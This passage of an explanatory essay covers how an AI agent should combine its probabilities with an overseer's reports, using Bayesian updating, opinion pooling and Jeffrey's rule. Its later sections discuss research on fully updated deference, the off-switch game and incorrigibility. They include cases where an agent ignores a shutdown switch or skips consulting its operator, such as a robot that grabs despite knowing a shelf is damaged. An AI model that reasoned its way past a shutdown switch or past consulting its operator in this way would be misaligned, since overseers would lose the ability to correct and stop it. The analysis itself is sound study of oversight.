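# How an AI agent should use probability judgements from an overseer whose model differs from its own

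## The problem and the terms it needs

An AI agent acting under uncertainty relies on probabilities it learned in training or from later observation. The people responsible for it may hold different ones. A developer might warn that some kind of failure is more common than the agent's probabilities imply, or an auditor might estimate a particular risk. How the agent should use such judgements is a question in probability theory and in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and rational belief. Researchers studied versions of this question involving only human experts long before there were AI agents. According to *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025), they have been analysing rules for combining several people's probabilities since at least the 1960s.

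The agent is the AI system that must decide what to do, the overseer is the developer or auditor, and the report is the probability the overseer gives the agent. The problem is that the overseer's probability and the agent's own come from different models. The overseer had different assumptions and evidence, and may also sort the possible outcomes differently. If the agent simply copies the report, it discards whatever it knew that the overseer did not.

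### The database example

Suppose an agent is about to run a change on a database. It distinguishes three possibilities and gives each a probability: 0.02 that the change destroys data because the script is faulty, 0.08 that it destroys data because someone set the wrong permissions, and 0.90 that no data is lost. The agent's probability of data loss is therefore 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10. An auditor then reports that the probability of data loss is 0.40.

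Going ahead gains 1 if no data goes missing and costs 4 if some does, while holding back gives 0 either way. If p is the probability of loss, the expected value of going ahead is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 4 = 1 − 5p,

which is above zero only when p is below 0.2. At the agent's own 0.10, going ahead is worth 0.5 on average. At the auditor's 0.40 it is worth −1. So the disagreement decides the action, and a smaller one might not have: had the auditor reported 0.15, the agent could have gone ahead without working out whose number was better. What it needs to know is on which side of 0.2 its probability ought to fall once it has heard the auditor.

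### Credences, evidence and Bayes' rule

A person's credence in a proposition is the probability they assign to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* starts from a set of possibilities of which exactly one must hold, and lists three conditions on credences. No credence may be negative, the credences in the possibilities must sum to 1, and the credence in a proposition must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it true. The last condition allows the agent to add 0.02 and 0.08. One argument for these conditions is about betting. Someone with credence 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets pays, so a person who buys both spends $105 to get $100 back, whatever happens.

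An agent should change its credences when it gets new evidence. In the simplest case, the evidence rules some possibilities out. Their credences drop to zero, and the others grow by a common factor until they sum to 1 again. If the agent learned for certain that the permissions were right, the 0.08 would become zero and the agent would divide the other two credences by 0.92, giving about 0.022 for a faulty script and 0.978 for no loss. The second is still 45 times the first, because the evidence did not favour either possibility over the other.

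Evidence is usually less decisive than that. A failed test run is more to be expected if the script is faulty than if it is sound, but it can happen in both cases. Bayes' rule gives the change for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E).

The credence before the evidence, P(H), is the prior, and the credence afterwards, P(H given E), is the posterior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) also presents the rule in terms of odds, which are the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability of its negation. This version is easier to use when two parties compare notes:

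posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes’ Theorem* works through a drug test in a population where 3% use heroin. The test comes out positive for 95% of users and 10% of nonusers, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. If Joe, drawn at random from this population, tests positive, the odds that he uses heroin rise from 3:97 to 28.5:97, which is a probability of 0.227. Although the test is fairly good, Joe probably doesn't use heroin, because so few people in the population do.

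In the database case, the agent's prior odds of data loss are 1:9, and the threshold of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 1:4. A piece of evidence therefore changes the decision only if it is more than 2.25 times as probable when data loss is coming as when it is not.

Two people with different priors can agree on a likelihood ratio, for instance because both know how often the test errs. Any remaining dispute about the hypothesis then comes from their priors. Bayes' rule takes priors as given, and the coherence conditions on credences don't settle them either. In the encyclopedia's example, someone spends a day in the field and observes a hundred ravens, all of them black. With some coherent priors, this should raise the credence that the next raven is black, and with others it should lower it. Subjective Bayesians accept every coherent prior. Objective Bayesians also require, roughly, that credences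 be even across certain possibilities unless there is a reason for them not to be. On the subjective view, the agent at 0.10 and the auditor at 0.40 could have seen the same evidence and both reasoned from it without error.

### What a report leaves out

A posterior combines a prior with evidence, but a report gives only the posterior. Three doctors could each report the 0.227 from the drug test example for different reasons. The first started at 3% and saw Joe's positive result. The second saw no test but worked in a clinic where 22.7% of patients use heroin. The third started at one half and then saw evidence against drug use that was about 3.4 times as probable for a nonuser as for a user. Someone who hears only the number cannot tell whether the doctor saw any evidence, or whether that evidence favoured drug use.

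The auditor's 0.40 is a summary of the same kind. It might rest on a worrying log entry, or on a general view that database changes go wrong more often than agents expect. The agent could work out the strength of the auditor's evidence only if it also knew the auditor's prior. If both had already taken the same log entry into account, the agent would count that entry twice by treating the auditor's number as fresh evidence. The 0.40 is also the probability of loss from any cause, so it doesn't show how much of the risk comes from the script and how much from the permissions.

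### In what sense a trained model has a prior

So far the agent's credences have been written down in a table, as they are in some systems. But nobody gives a prior over data loss to a large language model, which is a neural network trained to predict the next token, or fragment of text. Its weights, the numerical settings learned in training, make some answers more probable than others before any particular evidence comes in. Zhang and McCoy (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, show this effect on tasks with a single right answer, such as counting or forming an acronym. Models sometimes get these wrong because the correct answer is an improbable sequence of tokens, and simply telling a model not to rely on its prior knowledge improved the results a great deal.

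A prior of this sort has to be inferred from outputs. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, borrowed a method from psychology. They told OpenAI's GPT-4 a man's current age and asked it to predict how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, asked again, and continued for twelve rounds in each of a hundred chains. If the respondent reasons by Bayes' rule, the predictions eventually follow its prior over lifespans, whatever the starting age.

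Zhu and Griffiths also tested whether priors recovered this way help explain the model's other behaviour. They used one to predict GPT-4's judgements about how strongly a protein affects a gene's activity. The recovered prior had a modest advantage over a prior that treats all strengths as equally probable. For proteins that promote the activity, its typical error was 0.19, against 0.21 for the other prior. For proteins that suppress it, the recovered prior matched the pattern of the judgements more closely, but its error was slightly larger, at 0.27 against 0.26. The method assumes that a model uses the information in its prompt in an at least roughly Bayesian way, and Zhu and Griffiths cite other work to support this.

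Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, need less than this. They treat the logarithm of a model's odds on each answer as the sum of a fixed term, a contribution from the prompt, and noise. Adding logarithms multiplies the odds, so this is the odds form of Bayes' rule, used to describe behaviour. To isolate the fixed term, they chose prompts that carry no evidence. They gave strings of random letters to three small models from Google and Meta and asked how many places in the alphabet someone had shifted the original text. Random letters don't favour any of the 26 possible shifts, yet all three models had clear preferences. Google's Gemma 3 4B put most of its weight around a single shift. Cheng and colleagues suggest this may be because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of three.

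They describe the prior as a summary of behaviour, not an object stored in the network, and do not claim that the models carry out Bayesian inference. Their experiments kept the evidence constant and so did not test how a model combines its prior with informative evidence, which is what an agent does when an auditor gives it a number. The researchers also chose the categories that each recovered prior covers. In a benchmark of social stereotypes, only six of the nine dimensions fitted the three answer categories they were using.

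A language model can also state a probability in words, and the stated number need not match its other probabilities. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) found large discrepancies between models' explicit answers to questions about probability and the probabilities they give to the next token in a text describing the same situation. Even when the text said that several outcomes were equally probable, the models tended to give the first a higher token probability. *AutoElicit* (2024) raises a similar doubt about priors. It collects a language model's predictions on a task, fits a simple statistical model to them, and compares the prior this implies with the one the language model states when asked.

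The credence that matters for the database agent is the one it in effect compares with 0.2 when it chooses. An agent might state a credence of 0.10 but behave as if it were 0.30. An auditor who corrected the stated number would then be correcting a number that the agent's choice doesn't depend on.

### Two meanings of "partition"

A partition divides a set of possibilities into cells that do not overlap and that together cover the whole set. Much of the literature on this problem uses the word in two senses, which differ in what the cells stand for.

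A model's hypothesis partition is the set of possibilities it distinguishes. The agent's has three cells: faulty script, wrong permissions, and no loss. The auditor's might have only two, loss and no loss, or it might divide losses by which table they affect. In either case, the two partitions don't match. This is the kind of difference that matters for rules that merge probabilities, because applying such a rule requires knowing which possibility each probability refers to.

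An information partition divides possible histories of the world into cells according to what an observer can know. The online essay *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* defines two histories as belonging to the same cell if the observer would have exactly the same information in both. If the agent has seen only the result of a test run, and the auditor has seen both that result and the permissions log, then histories where the log contains an error and histories where it is clean fall into one cell for the agent and separate cells for the auditor. The auditor's partition is finer, meaning the auditor is better informed.

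An agent can have a finer hypothesis partition than its overseer and still know less about what will happen. The agent separates script faults from permission faults without knowing which of them, if either, is about to occur. An auditor who lumps the two together may know far more about whether data will go missing.

The best-known theorem in the area, from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), concerns two people with the same prior whose posteriors for some event are common knowledge: each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Their posteriors must then be equal, even if they rest on different information. The theorem assumes that both people share one space of possible worlds, so it does not cover parties who describe the possibilities in different terms.

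### Five answers

There are five main proposals for how the agent should use the auditor's 0.40. It can treat the report as evidence and apply Bayes' rule, based on how much more likely this auditor would be to say 0.40 if loss were coming than if it were not. It can combine 0.10 and 0.40 by a fixed formula, such as an average. It can defer to the auditor and adopt 0.40 as its own credence. It can keep its credence at 0.10 but choose its action using the auditor's probabilities. Or the two can exchange estimates, each revising in response to the other's latest number, until they agree.

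## Treating the overseer's probability as evidence

A Bayesian agent treats the auditor's statement as evidence. It learns that this auditor, asked about this change, said 0.40, and it updates on that fact just as it would on a failed test run. *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (Morris 1974) set out this approach and presented it as the first theory of how to use experts that fully fits the subjective view of probability. A decision maker first writes down what they know about an expert, and Bayes' rule then determines how far the expert's opinion should change their own. This approach is usually called supra-Bayesianism, which *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty* (Roussos 2020) traces to work by Keeney and Raiffa in 1976. By the time *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek 1986) surveyed the field, there were enough rival solutions to need a taxonomy.

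In odds form, the rule is

new odds of loss = old odds × P(auditor says 0.40 given loss) / P(auditor says 0.40 given no loss).

Suppose the agent has records of the auditor's past reports. The auditor reported 0.40 for 12% of the changes that later destroyed data and for 4% of those that did not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the agent's odds go from 1:9 to 1:3, a credence of 0.25. That is above the threshold of 0.2, so the agent holds back.

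The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the number 0.40. The result would be the same if the auditor had said "amber" on the same occasions. Roussos counts this among four objections to the approach, because an expert's probability seems to be a number one's own credence should be close to, whereas conditioning treats it as just another observation. He also gives the Bayesian reply that the agent should respond to everything about the report, including who made it and in what circumstances. This reply is convincing when the agent has good records. If an auditor says 0.40 before every change, sound or not, the report gives no information about whether a change is sound, and conditioning correctly leaves the agent's probability unchanged.

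### Dividing out the overseer's prior

Few agents will have a record for every number an auditor might give. The alternative is to work back from the report to the evidence behind it. If the auditor reasons by Bayes' rule, dividing the auditor's posterior odds by the auditor's prior odds gives the likelihood ratio of the auditor's evidence, which the agent can apply to its own odds:

agent's new odds = agent's old odds × (auditor's posterior odds / auditor's prior odds).

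The report of 0.40 corresponds to odds of 2:3. What it does to the agent's credence of 0.10 depends on where the auditor started.

| Auditor's prior | Likelihood ratio | Agent's new credence | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12.67 | 0.585 | hold back |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.10 | go ahead |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.069 | go ahead |

An auditor who started at 0.40 has seen nothing that favours either outcome, so the agent should keep its own probability unchanged. One who started at 0.50 has seen evidence against data loss, so the agent should become more confident that the change is safe, even though the auditor's probability of data loss is still four times the agent's original one. The agent's choice changes at an auditor's prior of about 0.23, so the agent only needs to know whether the auditor started above or below that figure.

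The 0.585 in the first row can be right even though it is higher than either party's number. *Bayesian Group Belief* (Dietrich, 2008) explains why. Suppose every member of a group gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.7. If they all started at 0.5, each has separately found evidence for it, so the group's probability should be above 0.7. If they all started above 0.7, each has found evidence against it, so the group's probability should be below 0.7.

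Dietrich derives a formula for people who share a prior and whose evidence is independent given the truth. For each hypothesis, the formula multiplies the people's posteriors and divides by the prior raised to the power n − 1, where n is the number of people. It then scales the results to sum to 1. With two people and a shared prior of 0.05, loss gets 0.10 × 0.40 / 0.05 = 0.80 and no loss gets 0.90 × 0.60 / 0.95 = 0.57, which again makes the probability of loss 0.585. The formula uses only the probabilities, not the evidence itself, so people can combine information that would take too long to describe, or that they could not put into words, as long as each gives a prior and a posterior.

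The formula requires only that the jurors' evidence be independent given the truth. This means that once we know whether the defendant is guilty, learning one juror's evidence doesn't help us predict the other's. Their evidence can still be correlated when we don't know, because guilt makes both jurors more likely to see signs of it.

The correction also requires the agent to accept the auditor's reading of the auditor's own evidence. Dietrich states this as an explicit axiom. If one juror notices a strange expression on the defendant's face, the group adopts that juror's view of how probable such an expression is in a guilty person and in an innocent one. He defends this partly on practical grounds, because the other jurors did not see the expression and may have no opinion about those probabilities. But an auditor can misjudge a log entry as easily as misjudge a prior, and the correction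 passes that mistake on to the agent in full.

### When the prior is unknown

The agent often won't know the auditor's prior. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) suggest replacing it in the formula with a break-even point, the report that would leave the agent's probability unchanged. The break-even point can also correct for a known bias. In their example, a basketball fan thinks a fellow fan is too optimistic about tonight's game, so she might set the break-even point at 0.6 and treat only a higher number as evidence for a win. An agent dealing with an auditor who routinely reports 0.40 could likewise set it at 0.40.

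Without such an adjustment, the break-even point for a yes-or-no question is one half. Easwaran and colleagues show that this suits a reporter who rounds their credence to the nearest tenth, and whose probability of giving each report is proportional to the report's size when the proposition is true and to one minus its size when it is false. A report of 0.4 then has a probability of 4/55 if loss is coming and 6/55 if not, a ratio of 2/3, as in the last row of the table. Updating on this ratio is the same as multiplying the two parties' probabilities and normalising, which *Combining Expert Judgments* derives as the right response to a calibrated expert.

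The agent might also be unsure whether the auditor's prior was 0.05 or 0.50. Suppose it thinks the two equally likely and expects either sort of auditor to report 0.40 equally often when no loss is coming. The overall likelihood ratio is then the average of 12.67 and 0.67, or 6.67, and the agent's credence becomes 0.43. Averaging the two answers in the table would have given 0.33, which is too low, because when loss is coming, an auditor who started at 0.05 is more likely to report 0.40 than one who started at 0.50.

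All of this assumes that the agent and the overseer divide the possibilities in the same way. The division matters because, as *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* points out, the likelihood ratio for a merged outcome such as "loss" depends on how probable its parts were beforehand.

### Combining the evidence instead

Suppose the agent and the auditor both began at 0.05. The agent saw a worrying log entry and moved to 0.10, which means the entry had a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. The auditor saw the same entry and something else, and moved to 0.40, for a total ratio of 12.67. That total includes the 2.1 that the agent has already used, so only a factor of 6 is new. The agent should adopt the auditor's 0.40, because the auditor knows everything the agent knows and more. Applying the full 12.67 would count the log entry twice and give 0.585. The agent can't tell from the two priors and two posteriors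 whether the evidence overlaps, because those numbers would be the same either way.

*Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) concludes from cases like this that people should combine their evidence and derive their probabilities from it. In the paper's example, Ahmed has seen 100 tosses of a coin, 30 of them heads, and Beatrice has seen 10 tosses, 3 of them heads. Both put the probability of heads at 0.3. If they saw different tosses, their combined evidence is 33 heads in 110. If all of Beatrice's tosses were among Ahmed's, it is 30 in 100. The average of their probabilities is 0.3 either way, but it doesn't show how much new tosses should change the group's estimate. Ten more heads would take 30 in 100 to 40 in 110, or 0.36, but would take 3 in 10 to 13 in 20, or 0.65.

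For the database agent, the amount of evidence behind the auditor's estimate can decide the action. Suppose every estimate is an observed frequency, and the agent's 0.10 comes from 10 losses in 100 earlier changes. If the auditor's 0.40 comes from 2 losses in 5 other changes, the combined record is 12 in 105, or 0.11, and the agent goes ahead. If the 0.40 comes from 40 losses in 100 other changes, the combined record is 50 in 200, or 0.25, and the agent holds back. If the agent had also seen 50 of the auditor's 100 changes, including 5 of the losses, counting the shared changes once gives 45 in 150, or 0.30.

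These records also show a limit of the prior-odds correction. If the auditor had started at 0.50, the correction would have lowered the agent's credence to 0.069, even though the auditor's record contains far more losses than the agent's. The correction suits evidence about this particular change, such as an error in its script. Records of other changes are evidence about how often changes fail in general, and two such records are not independent even given whether this change fails. Easwaran and colleagues acknowledge that when people are estimating chances, a result outside the range of their credences can be inappropriate.

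Combining evidence is the better method when possible. It requires the auditor to disclose the evidence, and the auditor and agent to identify which evidence they share. Once they have done this, the agent has little need for the auditor's probability. When the evidence is unavailable, Babic and colleagues offer their method only as a benchmark for judging which combinations are reasonable.

### What the agent has to know about the overseer

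Each version of the approach relies on a model of the overseer, and a full model has to cover a very large number of possibilities. Easwaran and colleagues count them for two propositions, which can be true or false in four combinations. If one other person states credences in multiples of 0.25, they could report 35 different sets of credences, so the listener has to assign probabilities to 140 possibilities. With two other people and multiples of 0.1, there are more than 300,000. The listener may also have no basis for these probabilities. For example, someone who has just met a professor from a distant university can hardly have had prior opinions about what that professor's credences would be.

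A Bayesian can reply that nobody has to carry out the calculation. People catch balls without doing trigonometry, and a rational agent might respond correctly to reports without listing every possible one. Roussos accepts this reply for a theory that only evaluates beliefs from outside, but thinks it fails for a theory meant as guidance, because it gives a policymaker no procedure to follow. A trained AI agent falls somewhere between these cases. Training might give it sensible responses to auditors that nobody wrote down, but then its developers have no written model to check for mistakes.

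Shortcuts that avoid modelling the overseer tend to require that model anyway. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* objects that Morris's multiplicative rule gives the decision maker no way to express how their own assessment depends on the expert's, and that calibrating the expert properly takes the work the rule was meant to save. An auditor's track record isn't enough either. According to *Calibration and the Expert Problem*, an expert's calibration has no useful definition independent of the decision maker. The event an auditor predicts could occur for 40% of the changes they rate at 0.40, and those ratings could still add nothing to what a particular agent knows.

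The agent's model of the auditor can therefore be wrong, with large effects. Suppose the auditor's prior was 0.05 but the agent believes it was 0.30. The agent calculates a likelihood ratio of 1.56, when the true ratio is 12.67. It raises its credence to 0.15 and goes ahead. The correct credence was 0.585, at which going ahead had an expected value of −1.9. The agent makes no error in probability theory, and it would believe it had taken the auditor's warning fully into account.

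### When there is nothing left to learn

Treating the report as evidence also affects oversight, because the report changes the agent's probability of loss only if it gives the agent new information. Once the agent has seen the log entry behind the auditor's 0.40 and knows how this auditor reads such entries, it can predict the report. Given what the agent knows, the report is then equally probable whether or not a loss is coming, so hearing it leaves the agent's probability of loss unchanged.

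Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, has described a general form of this as the problem of fully updated deference. Developers might hope to keep an AI correctable by making it uncertain about the goal it should pursue and aware that they know more about that goal than it does. It would then have a reason to let them shut it down. But it would have just as good a reason to learn what they know by observing them and then continue without them, even if it was still uncertain. Uncertainty that further observation of the developers would not reduce gives it no reason to defer to them.

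Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give the hopeful half of this argument a precise form. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human choose between those two outcomes. The human knows the value U that the action has for her, and the robot does not. If she always chooses correctly, the robot's gain from waiting is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

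where E is the robot's expectation. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could be above zero or below it. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting. If the human sometimes chooses wrongly, the robot waits only when its uncertainty is large enough to make up for her mistakes.

The database case can serve as a version of this game. Suppose the auditor has a switch and always knows whether data will go missing. If the agent's credence in data loss is 0.10, waiting is worth 0.9 to the agent and going ahead is worth 0.5. Now suppose the auditor makes the wrong choice one time in ten, whether or not the change is sound. If p is the probability of loss, waiting is worth 0.9 − 1.3p and going ahead is still worth 1 − 5p. When p is 0.10, the agent still waits, because waiting is worth 0.77 and going ahead is worth 0.5. When p is below about 0.027,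 the agent goes ahead without asking.

An agent could fall below that line because it has learned that the change is safe, or because its model left something out. Suppose an agent never considered wrong permissions. Its credence in loss is 0.022, which reflects only the risk from the script, so it ignores the switch. The auditor might be using the switch because of the permissions, but the agent attributes this to the auditor's error rate.

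*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) makes this objection to the off-switch result. The off-switch game comes from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a broader setting in which a human and a robot share a reward that only the human knows, and the robot learns about it by interacting with her. Carey constructed cases in which programmers had made mistakes in the robot's prior or in the reward functions it considers. In these cases the robot no longer regards the shutdown command as useful information, so it loses its incentive to obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' result holds for a robot with the right model, but its programmers may want the switch most when the model is wrong.

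In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) examined a longer exchange, in which a human gives a series of orders and a robot infers her preferences from them. They proved that if the human is not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on her inferred preferences can always do better than one that follows her orders. When they tested faulty models, a robot whose model omitted features that mattered to the human could do worse than an obedient one. Extra, irrelevant features did less harm and made the robot more likely to obey. They also suggested a way for a robot to detect missing features. With a sound model, its inferences should rarely favour disobeying early orders, so if they do, the robot has reason to suspect the model and fall back on obedience.

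### Private information on both sides

In the off-switch game, only the human has private information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds the possibility that an agent that has inspected the system may know about dangers its overseer can't see. Its game is played in rounds, and actions in one round do not change the physical situation in the next. In each round, the AI either carries out a proposed action or asks first, and the human either trusts the proposal or oversees it. The off-switch game is a special case of this game.

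Tong's main example is a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf is sound, which the operator cannot check from the floor, but only she knows how much she cares about speed and accidents. For her, the grab is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged. She puts the probability of damage at 0.30, so she expects a gain of 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = 49. If she treats a question from the robot as uninformative, she will approve the grab whenever it asks. Asking reduces the payoff by 100, so the robot makes the grab without asking, even when it knows that the shelf is damaged, and the stack will probably fall.

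The outcome changes if the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when the shelf is damaged. A question then raises the operator's credence in damage to 1, and she stops the grab. The robot gains on average by asking if it thinks the probability that she is someone who would want the grab stopped is more than 100/840, or about 0.12. In the example that probability is 0.5, and the average gain over never asking is 96 per round.

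This failure differs from fully updated deference because the robot stops consulting the operator well before it has learned what she knows. It stops because it predicts that her answer won't be useful. As long as she keeps trusting the robot, she never overrides it, so it learns nothing about her preferences and its credence stays at 0.5. The problem can correct itself over many rounds, either because the operator sees stacks fall and becomes more suspicious, or because the robot accepts a loss by asking even though she will trust it this time, so that she takes its questions seriously later.

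Both sides in Tong's game start from the same joint prior over the operator's preferences and the state of the shelf. After each round, they use Bayes' rule to update on everything that happened in public. This gives them the same public belief, which each combines with their own private information, so any disagreement comes from that information. In the database case, the agent and the auditor may also disagree because they had different priors, and they can't compute a shared public belief until each knows the other's prior. Tong's proofs apply to a simplified game in which the two sides also share a payoff and know the costs, and don't establish how trained agents behave.

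### Whether a correct agent should stop deferring

A Bayesian would naturally reply that an agent with a correct model should update fully. If the true probability of loss is 0.01 and the auditor errs one time in ten, waiting is worth 0.887 and going ahead is worth 0.95. An agent that waited would lose about 0.06 on each change because of the auditor's mistakes. The proof by Milli and colleagues supports this reply, which is hard to fault as an account of what an agent with a correct model should do.

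But an agent with a wrong model does the same calculation. The agent that overlooked permissions expects to gain about 0.02 per change by ignoring the switch. If the true probability of loss is 0.10, it instead loses 0.27. The agent cannot tell from its own credences whether its model is correct.

Giving the agent some doubt about its model helps at first. Suppose the second agent assigns a 5% probability to the hypothesis that its model is wrong and that each change has an even chance of destroying data. Its overall credence in loss is then about 0.046, which is enough for it to wait. A doubt of just over 1% would be enough. But the agent also updates this hypothesis, and each sound change roughly halves its odds. After three sound changes in a row, the agent stops waiting again. If the true probability of loss is 0.10 per change, this will happen 73% of the time. Carey concluded that obedience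 to a shutdown command should depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that people can verify, rather than on the agent's whole prior.

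## Combining the two probabilities by a fixed rule

To condition on the auditor's probability, the agent needs a model of the auditor, which it usually lacks. It can instead use a fixed rule that takes the two probabilities, and perhaps a weight for each, and returns a new credence.

Such a rule may still need to be consistent with Bayes' rule. In *Learning from Others*, Bradley asks whether conditioning on the reports would have given the same result under some set of prior probabilities. If not, no Bayesian could have reached the rule's answers.

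The agent has to choose a new credence in data loss and work out how its other credences should change to fit. The second task is easier to explain, so it comes first.

### Jeffrey's rule

Suppose the agent has somehow decided that its credence in data loss should rise from 0.10 to 0.25. It also has credences about the cause, 0.02 for a faulty script and 0.08 for wrong permissions. Ordinary conditioning doesn't say what to do with these, because the agent has not become certain of anything. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases in 1965. If the credence in E moves to x, the new credence in any other proposition H is

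P′(H) = P(H given E) × x + P(H given not-E) × (1 − x).

The credences conditional on E and on not-E do not change. The agent thinks that if a loss occurs, there is a 0.2 probability that the script caused it and a 0.8 probability that the permissions did. Its new credences are therefore 0.05 for the script, 0.20 for the permissions and 0.75 for no loss. When x is 1, the rule is the same as ordinary conditioning.

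Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, identify a condition under which this shortcut gives the same credences as conditioning on the auditor's report. If the report is relevant to other matters only through its relevance to whether data will go missing, the agent can condition on the report to revise its credence in loss, then use Jeffrey's rule to revise its other credences, and get the same result. The condition fails if the auditor said 0.40 because of an error in the permissions log, since the report is then evidence for one cause of loss over the other.

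Several reports from the same person cause more trouble, because adopting a later report can undo an earlier one. Suppose the agent adopts the auditor's probability of 0.40 for loss, and Jeffrey's rule gives it 0.08 for loss from the script, 0.32 for loss from wrong permissions and 0.60 for no loss. The auditor then adds that the probability of a loss from wrong permissions is only 0.05. If the agent adopts this too and applies the rule again, the remaining 0.95 is divided between the script and no loss in their existing proportions, giving 0.11 and 0.84. The agent's credence in loss is now 0.16, and it goes ahead, although the auditor still puts the probability of loss at 0.40.

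Bradley describes this problem in general terms and recommends choosing a distribution that satisfies both reports. Here that gives probabilities of 0.35 for the script, 0.05 for the permissions and 0.60 for no loss. But in his four-cell example, many distributions satisfy both reports, and Jeffrey's rule does not determine which one to use.

### Virtual evidence

Jeffrey's rule fixes where a credence ends up. Another method, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl championed, fixes how far it moves. The agent receives a likelihood ratio λ and multiplies:

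new odds of E = old odds of E × λ.

With more than two possibilities, each one gets its own multiplier, and the agent then scales the results to sum to 1. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, but the multipliers come from a different source. To apply Bayes' rule, the agent looks up how probable some event is under each hypothesis, so the event has to be in its model. With virtual evidence, someone supplies the multipliers, and the agent updates as if it had observed something that justified them, so its model doesn't need to include such an event.

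The method suits an expert whose reasons the agent can't represent. One auditor might report that her findings are four times as probable if a loss is coming as if one isn't. A second, who ran different checks, might report that his are half as probable. If their findings are independent given the truth, the agent can multiply the two ratios to get 2. Its odds of a loss go from 1:9 to 2:9, a credence of about 0.18, and it goes ahead. It would get the same answer if it heard from the second auditor first.

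An auditor can also report evidence for one particular cause. If her finding is six times as probable under wrong permissions as under either alternative, the agent multiplies only its 0.08 for wrong permissions by 6. After scaling the probabilities to sum to 1, it has 0.01 for the script, 0.34 for the permissions and 0.64 for no loss, so it holds back.

Repetition affects the two methods differently. If the auditor tells the agent twice to set its credence in loss at 0.25, the credence is still 0.25 after the second instruction. Two pieces of virtual evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, raise it from 0.10 to 0.25 and then to 0.50. The second increase is right if the auditor has made two separate discoveries, but if she has mentioned the same one twice, the credence should have stayed at 0.25.

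### Radical probabilism

Jeffrey went further than his rule in a view he called radical probabilism, which holds that a rational person can change their credences without having observed anything for certain and without following any formula. A standard Bayesian objection to this uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person accepts one by one as fair but that together lose them money whatever happens.

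Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.2 to finding an error in a log, and a probability of 0.3 to data loss given that it finds one. If it did find one, though, it would raise its probability of data loss to 0.5. A bookie who knows this buys a bet from the agent for 0.30 that pays 1 if data is lost and is called off if the agent finds no error. If the agent does find an error, the bookie sells it the same bet back for 0.50, so the agent loses 0.20 whether or not data is lost. To profit even if the agent finds no error, the bookie also sells it a side bet for 0.02 that pays 0.10 if it finds one. The agent then loses 0.12 if it finds an error and 0.02 if it doesn't.

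This works only if the bookie knows beforehand that the agent will move up. If it had moved down to 0.1, he would have lost money. The argument therefore shows only that an agent whose response is foreseeable should plan to respond by conditioning. An AI agent's probability can easily change in an unforeseeable way. For example, if the agent has only skimmed a long script, further computation may convince it that the script is sound, even though it has made no new observation and could not have predicted the result without doing the computation.

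Developers can run a copy of an agent ahead of time, so they could foresee updates that the agent cannot. A radical probabilist would answer that losing money to a better-informed bookie is no sign of irrationality, because such a bookie can win money from anyone.

The view still puts limits on how credences can change. One is known as conservation of expected evidence:

credence in X now = the average credence in X that one expects to have later.

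Suppose the agent's credence that data will be lost is 0.10, but it expects its credence to be 0.25 on average after talking to the auditor. A bookie can then charge the agent 0.25 for a certificate that will pay an amount equal to its later credence. He also pays the agent 0.10 for a bet that pays 1 if data is lost. After the conversation, he sells the bet back at the agent's new credence, which covers what he owes on the certificate. He keeps 0.15, the difference between the two initial prices. An agent that expects the auditor to raise its credence should therefore raise that credence before the conversation.

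Credences must also converge, which means they can't swing up and down forever. If an agent's credence keeps falling below 0.3 and rising above 0.5, a bookie can buy a bet from it at 0.4 each time the credence is low, charge it a small fee to cancel the bet each time the credence is high, and repeat this forever.

Ordinary conditioning does not guarantee convergence. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads one third of the time or two thirds of the time, and gives each a credence of one half. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, both credences return to one half, and the next toss raises one to two thirds and lowers the other to one third. If the coin is actually fair, this happens infinitely often.

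A Bayesian can reply that the agent should have included a fair coin among its hypotheses, but that helps only if someone knows what is missing, and an overseer's main worry may be that nobody does. Convergence constrains an agent with a wrong model in a way that Bayes' rule does not. But it doesn't determine where the credence should settle, and neither constraint determines how the agent should interpret a particular report of 0.40.

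### Who sets the ratio

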